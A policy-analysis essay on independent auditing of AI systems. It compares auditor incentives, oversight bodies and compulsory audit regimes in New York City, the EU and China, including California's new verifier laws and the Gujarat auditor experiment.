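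Brown makes the best case for principles over detailed rules. AI systems behave differently in different settings, and the claims that matter most are often new, so an auditor can't wait for a committee to write a rule for each one. A framework such as ISAE 3000 lets the auditor develop criteria for each case while keeping the same requirements for independence and evidence. Auditors of companies' environmental records and cybersecurity had to develop their methods similarly. Europe's slow progress supports the argument, since a detailed test requested in 2023 would have been obsolete by the time the Commission cited it.

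A weakness of principles is that a company can choose a lenient reading. "Adequate testing" could mean 50 requests or 50,000, and a company that prefers 50 can usually choose its own auditor. Defenders of principles can answer that criteria must be neutral and complete, so a good auditor would refuse to accept such a small test. But Brown acknowledges that the profession has not settled how many outputs make a sufficient sample. Until it does, an auditor who refuses is setting their professional opinion against the client's, and the client can look for another auditor.

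Both sides have a point, because the four parts of a standard become outdated at different rates. A requirement that a model must not give meaningful help with biological weapons could last for decades, while a test of whether a model meets it may last less than a year. It would make sense to keep the object and the requirement in a formal standard, and put the test methods and pass marks in a separate list with expiry dates, which a public body could revise several times a year. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for auditing work, with a standardised process in which auditors can still choose their methods and define their own measures.

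For hiring tools, most of the list of tests could stay the same for years, since selection rates mean the same thing whatever model the tool runs on. For frontier models, auditors could run a few shared tests for comparison, add their own for new dangers, and publish their reason for each choice. It would be difficult to find people to maintain the list, because they would need to know which tests are no longer useful for the newest models, and most people who know that already work for developers, evaluators or government testing bodies.

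## Who checks the auditors and who pays them

Auditors who know enough to judge a frontier model also have reasons to keep its developer happy. The developer usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides what the auditor may see. If it dislikes the report, it can hire another auditor next year. An auditor can often keep the client without lying, by accepting a narrow scope or a weak explanation.

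Refusing fees removes only part of the pressure on evaluators. Those funded by donations still need a developer's cooperation to test its next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them access. Relying on donors can also raise doubts about an evaluator. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many members fear an AI catastrophe.

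The collapse of Enron, an American energy company, showed that an auditor who depends on a client for income can end up approving misleading accounts. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for it, such as consulting. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts. Enron went bankrupt in 2001, and Andersen collapsed the next year. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, cites the case to show that one fraud can destroy an auditor. That risk ought to make auditors careful, but it didn't stop Andersen. False accounts also come to light sooner or later when a company goes bankrupt, whereas a careless report on an AI model may never be discovered if the model causes no disaster.

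### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, moved 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random, to a different system for two years:

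- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using better firms.

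Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The new rules were introduced together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

### What could carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Auditing five models a year at each of six developers would cost at most $18 million a year at the lowest assurance level, according to the estimates in the section on staff. Each developer could pay $3 million a year into a common fund, and none could then threaten its auditor's income. Payment would have to be compulsory, because otherwise a developer could leave the fund after a bad report. The law would also have to guarantee auditors access, or a developer could still punish its auditor by withholding it.

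Random assignment is harder to apply to AI, because only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks and some of them will have a conflict of interest. Gujarat had plenty of auditors who could take the same measurements. A new auditor also needs weeks to learn a company's systems, and each change of auditor exposes the company's secrets to more people. A neutral body could instead choose an auditor from a short list and keep it in place for about three years.

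Back-checks suit AI tests well because a second team can rerun a test on a saved copy of the model under the same conditions, which is impossible with smoke that has already dispersed. Using government testers or a secure enclave could avoid exposing the model to many more people. Interviews and judgements about a company's safety culture are much harder to repeat.

Random checks would be a weaker deterrent for frontier audits because there are few of them. If inspectors recheck 20% of results, they have a 67% chance of catching at least one of five false readings (1 − 0.8⁵), but only a 20% chance of catching an auditor who softens a single conclusion. A frontier scheme should therefore recheck part of every audit.

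Paying auditors for accuracy requires a true value to check their answers against, which exists for a hiring tool's selection rates but not for a conclusion that catastrophic risk is low.

Honest reports probably changed how plants in Gujarat behaved because the pollution regulator could punish or even close them. Under the White House accord, a bad report carries no penalty, so better incentives for auditors might make reports more accurate without making developers more careful. The Gujarat package is better suited to ordinary products such as hiring and lending tools, because thousands of these tools need similar measurements and many auditors could learn to take them.

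### What an accreditor can take away

An accreditation body checks the audit firm rather than each audit. It reads the firm's procedures and staff records, visits its offices and watches its auditors on a real job. It then accredits the firm for particular kinds of work and returns regularly. If the firm's standards slip, the body can suspend, narrow or withdraw the accreditation. Accreditors can now use ISO/IEC 42006 to assess firms that certify AI management systems. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that a "pay-for-play business" will always look partial, so someone above the auditors has to make sure they follow the rules.

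Accreditors generally can't fine a firm or correct a report it has already issued. If accreditation is voluntary, a firm that loses it can keep selling audits, so losing it matters much only when a law or important customers require it. Audit firms also pay their accreditors, which creates the same conflict of interest one level up. Each EU country limits this by having a single national accreditation body, so firms can't choose a lenient one, while in the United States several accreditors compete.

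The White House accord doesn't require accreditation or anything equivalent. Desai complains that it doesn't define a qualified assessor or independence, or cover how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls to judge whether they work. Desai, whose company sells such audits, wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start and to have their work independently reviewed.

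### Inspecting the auditors' work

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the auditors of listed companies. These companies still choose and pay their auditors, but independent directors now have to do the hiring instead of managers, and an auditor can't sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits.

Fees from listed companies and brokers fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal market regulator, appoints the board's members and approves its rules. PCAOB inspectors visit audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. They check whether the evidence in selected audit files supports the auditor's opinion. The board can fine a firm, ban individuals, or revoke a firm's registration, which bars it from auditing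 listed companies.

Its inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest American firms, the 2024 figure was 20%. These figures overstate how common bad audits are, because inspectors choose many audits that look risky. Too little evidence also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. But weak work is still common after two decades of inspections.

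There is better evidence that inspection helps. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that let the board inspect them with those in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in clients' controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* calls the American system "relatively effective" and reports a suggestion that AI should have similar boards.

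Brundage and colleagues propose such an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. The workload looks manageable. If the body checked 30 audits a year that had each taken 180 person-days, and spent a fifth of the original effort on each, it would need 1,080 person-days, or between five and six full-time inspectors. The inspectors would have to be as skilled as the auditors, though, and would often come from the same few organisations.

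Moving staff between inspectors and auditors is risky. In the years before 2018, former PCAOB employees helped partners at the accounting firm KPMG obtain the PCAOB's secret lists of audits it would inspect. KPMG later paid a $50 million penalty. An AI auditor who learned in advance which tests an inspector would repeat could do those carefully and neglect the rest.

### State-licensed verifiers in California and Virginia

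Fathom favours a competitive market of verifiers, and its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* sets out terms for one. The government would set safety outcomes, and AI companies could choose to have licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) check their systems in return for a trusted label and "legal clarity". Fathom sponsored California's Senate Bill 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, but the final law contains little of this bargain.

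In June, SB 813 would still have created a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Amendments in August removed the commission and the standards. Legislators had also removed a provision from an older version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), that would have given developers of certified systems some protection in court.

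The final text of the bill, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), still includes a way of recognising verifiers. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria. Applicants must show their qualifications and explain the tests and measures they would use. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing a verifier that take account of misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

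The assessed company may pay the verifier at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The company can still influence the verifier by making next year's contract depend on this year's result. The law also doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit.

A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer a case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules because their own board supervises them.

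Earlier drafts of that law banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version only forbids them to seek or accept a job with the client during the audit, and adds a general ban on audits where a relationship would reasonably be expected to impair independence. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves in both directions between auditors and clients. A strict period would shrink an already small supply of auditors, but without one, an auditor can write a lenient report to improve their chances of a job with the client, then apply as soon as the audit ends.

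Business groups opposed both laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said they would add California's own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, but that OpenAI supported them. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes an earlier letter in which other trade groups complained that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and had no framework to govern auditors' conduct. If the lack of each is a reason to delay the other, neither required audits nor rules for auditors will ever start.

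Virginia has not licensed any IVOs. According to Brown, its legislature asked a commission to study whether a framework for them is feasible, including which risks verifiers can measure, and to report by 1 November 2026. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned. Illinois's compulsory audits start a year before California's register has to open, so the first Illinois auditors may have no state licence.

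### A clearinghouse to assign and pay auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to the Gujarat design. It proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and oversee their firms. AI companies would pay fees into the system instead of hiring auditors directly. The proposal argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so the government should supervise private auditors rather than do all the testing itself. But a clearinghouse under political control could have the same problem if officials chose auditors they expected to please the president.

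The biggest weakness of the clearinghouse proposal is that the fee is "opt-in". Careful companies would be the most likely to join, because they would have the least to fear from a neutral auditor. Congress could bring in other companies by making membership a condition of selling to the federal government, or by requiring audits and accepting only those that the clearinghouse assigns.

Two other proposals aim to keep developers' money from influencing decisions. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes an independently managed pooled fund, open only to assessors with a record in red-teaming and strong internal security. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* would let developers pay for shared testing tools but not for deciding what counts as safe. This limit is sensible, since an auditor with a secure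 income can still do little if the developer has paid for a weak standard.

A self-regulatory body would give the industry more influence. In a design published by Lawfare, developers would elect the industry's representatives on the board, and only the board could remove a member. This protects the board from politicians but not from the companies, whose influence would depend largely on how many seats they get.

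### Britain's plan for a profession

Britain has started with the auditors. The government has asked a consortium to prepare a code of ethics and a skills framework for a future assurance profession, as Brown recounts. Buyers could eventually look for a qualified AI auditor as they would a chartered accountant. This would help most with ordinary products, where customers can't judge an auditor's skill and there are too many audits for a central body to arrange.

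The plan doesn't change who chooses or pays the auditor. A code of ethics that requires auditors to resist pressure from clients will have little force until a professional body can investigate complaints and expel members, and until expelled members lose work as a result. Brown also cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which wants the profession to be "plural rather than in the hands of a few consultancies". Expensive qualifications could instead concentrate the profession in large firms if only they can afford to train people.

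| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays the auditor | Main sanction on a bad auditor | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | A random draw | A central fund | Lower pay for inaccurate readings | Two-year trial |
| PCAOB | Independent directors of the audited company | The audited company | Fines; loss of registration | In use for company accounts |
| California's two laws | The audited company | Usually the audited company | Loss of IVO status; removal from the register | IVO criteria due by 2028, register by 2029 |
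| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | A fund from industry fees | Presumably loss of accreditation | Proposal |
| British profession | The audited company | The audited company | None yet | In development |

### Auditors' liability and safe harbours

An auditor who could lose a lawsuit has a reason to be careful even when the client would prefer a less careful audit. But according to Fathom, it is still almost entirely unclear whether the evaluator, the developer or the company using the system is liable when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm.

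Too much liability would drive auditors away. Suppose an auditor charges $500,000 for an audit and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having to pay $1 billion for a mistake. The expected cost is $100,000, a fifth of the fee, and a single claim would bankrupt most firms. If the law limited liability to $5 million, the expected cost would be $500, which is too little to make anyone more careful. A reasonable compromise would limit liability for honest mistakes but not for fraud or recklessness. Auditors could insure against the rest, although Shea Brown told Fathom that they still need policies designed for this work.

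A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Outside researchers need one because testing a product's security can mean breaking its terms of use, and the company could then sue them or close their accounts. NTIA suggests that a healthy evaluation field may need both liability for auditors and protection for researchers. Brundage and colleagues would also protect auditors, but only those who follow established good practice.

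Protecting developers is more controversial. Under the abandoned version of California's bill, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, and an injured person would have had to rebut that. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from the most lenient certifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. California's final law makes an audit under its standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. A judge or jury can therefore consider how good the audit was, and a superficial one should do little to protect the developer.

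### Insurance and public procurement

Insurers could pay for audits instead of the companies being audited, which want favourable reports. An insurer wants an accurate report because it loses money if it underestimates a risk. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural clients for auditors for this reason, but they say there is little evidence yet on alternatives to payment by the auditee and don't recommend any one model. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which is behind AIUC-1 and has a commercial interest in insurer-funded audits.

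Insurance works best for moderate losses that happen often, such as data leaks or a customer-service agent that promises refunds it shouldn't, because insurers soon collect enough claims to learn which audits predict trouble. It works less well for catastrophes because policies have limits. If a policy pays at most $100 million and a disaster causes $10 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1% of the loss and has little reason to pay for an expensive audit to help prevent the other 99%. Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from policies, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to have explicit cover.

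Governments can create demand for audits through procurement, without passing a new law. California already requires AI vendors that want state contracts to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence.

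An agency that is buying a product can also use the contract to fix the conflict of interest. It can choose the auditor, pay the fee as part of the project's cost, and require the full report before it signs. On a $20 million contract, a $200,000 audit would add 1%. This doesn't cover companies that never sell to the government, and an agency in a hurry may accept a superficial report. But a small town or school district without its own experts could copy a state's contract terms, and perhaps use the same audit.

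## What compulsory audits have produced so far

New York City, the European Union and China have each made audits or tests compulsory for one kind of digital system, and all three schemes have run for more than two years. New York's scheme, which covers hiring tools, is by far the smallest and the one researchers have studied most closely. It shows how a law can require audits but result in very few.

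### What a New York bias audit calculates

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen candidates for a job or promotion with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

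The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool passes to the next stage, and divides it by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women.

American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. They also consider whether the gap could be due to chance. The gap between selection rates of 40% and 30% is not statistically significant with 100 men and 100 women (z = 1.48, where the usual minimum is 1.96), but it is with 200 of each (z = 2.10). New York's law requires neither test. An employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination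 laws still apply.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a gap among the highest-scoring applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, for a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of those are men, then 3% of the women and 7% of the men get interviews, for a ratio of 0.43.

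An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city's example has 2,571 applicants, so groups of 51 or fewer can be omitted. The only ratio below 0.8 in the example is 0.789, for Native American women, and an auditor could omit it because there are only 17 of them. The exemption makes statistical sense because one selection can change a small group's ratio a lot. The tool selected seven of the 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

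The New York audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it does not measure age bias. The first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, involved a system that automatically rejected all older applicants.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 the notice. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

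An earlier search found 19 reports within a month of the law's start, five of them from vendors. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) gives the same total for the first six months. The two counts may share data, but neither is evidence that many employers began publishing reports later.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that counts a tool's score for 60% of a decision and a recruiter's opinion for 40% must have an audit, while one that uses the same software but weights the two equally doesn't need one. Outsiders can't see the weights, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's own view of them. When an employer's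 website has no audit, outsiders therefore can't tell whether the employer has no tool, has an exempt tool or is ignoring the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few given that auditors interviewed for a companion study said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began searching.

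An employer's lawyer could easily recommend not publishing an audit that shows a bad ratio. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a federal discrimination case could cost far more. Publishing a bad ratio gives plaintiffs evidence for such a case, and employers who publish get no legal protection. A law that required every audit to go to a public register, whatever the result, would stop employers from choosing whether to publish.

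The law's other aim was to help applicants decide whether to accept assessment by a tool. The students often couldn't find the notice or the audit in half an hour, after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. An applicant who did find them could ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer would not usually have to provide one. The applicant also wouldn't know whether a human recruiter was any fairer.

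### What pooled data can hide

New York lets several employers rely on one audit of a vendor's tool that combines their data, as long as those with their own records contribute them. This is much cheaper than auditing each employer separately, but averages across the combined data can hide discrimination in particular jobs.

Suppose two employers each receive 100 applications from men and 100 from women. The first selects 50 men and 35 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.70. The second selects 50 men and 55 women. Together they select 50% of men and 45% of women, and the pooled ratio of 0.90 obscures the larger disparity at the first employer.

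In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all assessed by pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. Overall, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to these positions. The adverse impact occurred even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model.

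The applications date from December 2018 to December 2022, before New York began enforcing its law, so they can't show whether the law changed anything. They do show that a yearly audit of the pooled data could have reported no ratio below 0.8 for any racial group even though the tool disadvantaged Black applicants in dozens of jobs. Race was missing for about 60% of applicants. A New York audit must count the people whose group is unknown, but it can leave them out of its calculations.

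### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The city department that enforces the law relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

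The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The department had a workbook for such reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it used neither properly.

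All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the department missed faults in published audits, but it provides no evidence about employers that published none, which are likely to have the more serious violations.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to find out why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the possible violations the comptroller had identified. Its claim about non-compliance is weak, because a department that doesn't look for violations will seldom see evidence that they are widespread. Its claim about resources is more convincing,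 since the council gave it a technical law to enforce on top of its ordinary work.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former senior federal consumer-protection official who is interested in algorithmic decisions. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, so the department could ask a sample of large employers which tools they use and how much weight they give each one. Outside researchers could not obtain this information.

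### Europe's audits of very large platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is much clearer about who it covers. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates each one by name, so a designated company can't avoid an audit by describing its software differently.

The company hires and pays an independent auditor every year to check whether it has met all its duties under the Act, from handling complaints to assessing the risks its service creates for society. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", a term from accounting for a high but not absolute degree of confidence. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the regulator can instead call for an expert's report when it suspects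 a failure, so a company it never suspects may never have one.

The Act limits but doesn't remove the conflict of interest that comes from companies choosing their own auditor each year. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. A firm can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, or sell it other services related to the subject of the audit for a year before or after.

Large accounting firms did much of the auditing. EY audited Facebook and Instagram and KPMG audited TikTok in the first round, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which analyses the reports published in late 2024. The reports cited in *Doing Audits Right* (2025) also include EY's audits of YouTube, Snapchat, Pinterest, Apple's App Store and four Google services: Search, Maps, Play and Shopping. EY thus audited at least ten of the largest services in Europe in a single round. This concentration makes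 reports easier to compare, but a mistake in EY's method could affect all ten.

Each audit report must end with an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", as *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) sets out. Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable for them. The company then has a month to say in writing what it will do, or why it won't follow a recommendation. It must publish the audit report and its response, though it can remove confidential information.

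One negative finding makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that meets 49 of 50 duties can get the same opinion as one that meets 10. The share of duties a platform passes is more informative, but it gives a missing contact address as much weight as a poor assessment of risks to children, so readers still have to look at the individual findings.

### Recommender systems and risk assessments

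Some duties are easy to audit. A very large platform must offer at least one version of its feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. An auditor can set up two accounts, watch football videos on one and cookery videos on the other, switch off profiling on both, and see whether the feeds still differ.

It was much harder to judge whether the recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees, created risks for society, because the auditors had almost none of the shared criteria that Brown noted were missing.

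The Commission's draft rules for auditors used three concepts from accounting, as *Addressing the regulatory gap* describes. Inherent risk is the chance of a breach given the nature of the service, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Financial auditors often multiply them. If the three are 40%, 50% and 25%, the chance that a breach exists and escapes everyone is:

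0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 5%

An auditor who wants a lower figure can reduce detection risk by doing more tests. This works for a duty such as answering complaints, where a sample shows how often the company fails. For the effects of a recommender system, the first number is a guess, because there is no agreement on what counts as a breach.

*Auditing Recommender Systems* proposes building the audit around risk scenarios. For example, an auditor might use test accounts to measure how quickly dieting videos fill the feed of a 14-year-old who watches a few of them. This gives the auditor something definite to measure, but the result covers only that scenario, and somebody still has to decide how many dieting videos are too many.

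Checking a platform's risk assessment against actual content would also take a lot of work, since the auditor has to sample posts and have lawyers decide which are illegal. If one post in 1,000 broke the law, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten illegal posts, with a 95% margin of error of about six. The auditor could conclude only that the true share was probably between 0.04% and 0.16%. At two minutes a post, labelling the sample would take about 42 working days, and repeating this in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 1,000 working days. An auditor with less time will tend to check that the company followed a sensible process and leave the accuracy of its conclusions largely untested.

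A negative opinion carries no automatic penalty. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but it has to investigate and prove the breach itself. It can open an investigation without an audit. In 2024 it opened formal proceedings against the shopping platform Temu, which had come under the strictest rules only that autumn and had not yet had its first yearly audit. Audits may be more useful to the Commission in later rounds, when an auditor can check whether a company kept the promises it made after the previous report.

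### China's tests and filings

In China, a public AI service that can influence opinion needs approval before launch. The company files its security assessment with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview of China's AI rules, traces the approach to regulations on recommendation algorithms from March 2022 and on synthetic media from January 2023. Providers of recommendation services must also let users switch off personalised recommendations, much as very large platforms must in Europe.

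The company does most of the testing itself or hires someone to do it. The bank of 2,000 questions described in the section on government testing bodies is only one part. Under the same technical requirements of 2024, the company also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions across all 31 kinds of risk | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
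| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse anything sensitive. The questions the model must answer include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so it has to discuss these subjects acceptably.

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "core socialist values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and damage to the country's image. Nine concern discrimination, and five concern commercial wrongs such as infringing intellectual property. Seven concern the rights of individuals, including privacy, and two concern the accuracy of answers in specialised uses such as medicine. The company must write at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk, but only 20 for each of the others.

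The pass mark of 90% allows up to 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. That would be a very poor result in a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, where a single answer could matter. The pass mark better suits a regulator that wants ordinary conversations to stay within limits and can punish the company when they don't. Because officials question the model too, a company can't be sure of passing by preparing only for its own tests.

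The volume is far greater in China than in New York or Europe. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing and local regulators had registered 435 applications that run on a model already on file, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). More than half of the filings came in 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 48 services and 46 applications for January and February, and its later notice adds 72 services and 49 applications for March and April, bringing the totals to 868 services and 530 applications.

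Registering each application separately makes sense because the regulator doesn't have to repeat the tests of the underlying model, but this approach can miss faults in the application itself.

Many products still break the rules. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that the regulator took action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign, about ten times the number of services and applications on file in April. The total shows that the regulator looks for violations instead of waiting for complaints, though it doesn't separate products that had skipped the filing from those that had broken some other rule.

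### Coverage, cost and consequences

| | New York City | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Hiring and promotion tools that the employer considers decisive | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Public generative AI services that can influence opinion |
| Examiner | An independent auditor | An independent auditor | The company or a firm it hires, then officials |
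| Depth | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity | All duties under the Act, mostly through documents, controls and samples | Thousands of questions about what the model says |
| Main cost | One set of calculations on existing records | A large outside team every year | Writing questions and checking answers before launch |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website | The report and the company's response, with redactions | Names of approved services, without test results |
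| Consequences | Up to $1,500 a day for having no audit; none for a bad ratio | Recommendations; fines up to 6% of turnover after an investigation | No lawful launch without approval |

New York's audit is the cheapest of the three but produced the fewest reports relative to the number of companies that might owe one, so price doesn't explain how many companies complied. The three audits differ mainly in who decides that a company is covered and what happens if it does nothing. In Europe, the Commission decides which companies are covered, based on user numbers. China's definition is as vague as New York's, but a company that wrongly assumes it isn't covered can lose its product.

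Europe and New York show that an audit industry can form quickly once a law creates demand, though good audit criteria have taken longer to appear. In Europe, accounting firms that had never audited a recommender system produced long reports on the largest platforms in the first year they were due. In New York, where the trade had barely existed before the law, the students found 13 different audit reports within about four months.

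No regime combines the best features of the three. Europe publishes the most but relies on auditors the platforms choose. China's regulator tests products before their public release, but outsiders can't see the results or tell whether a model failed for giving dangerous advice or for criticising the government. New York's formula is the easiest to repeat, and it would cost little to apply it to each job separately and require employers to send every result to the city.

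### Whether the audits reduced harm

Nobody has shown that any of the three made people safer or decisions fairer. Impact ratios in New York could rise from year to year because tools improved, or because employers with bad results stopped publishing them. The employer that gave up automated tools for New York jobs reduced algorithmic bias there, but its recruiters may discriminate more than the software did.

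A better study would take a vendor's records, as Bommasani and colleagues did, and compare jobs in New York with similar jobs elsewhere, before and after July 2023. For example, if the share of positions with adverse impact fell from 11% to 7% in New York and from 11% to 10% elsewhere, the law might account for about three percentage points of New York's fall. The researchers would need data from employers that published nothing as well as from those that did, so in practice the city would have to require vendors to provide it.

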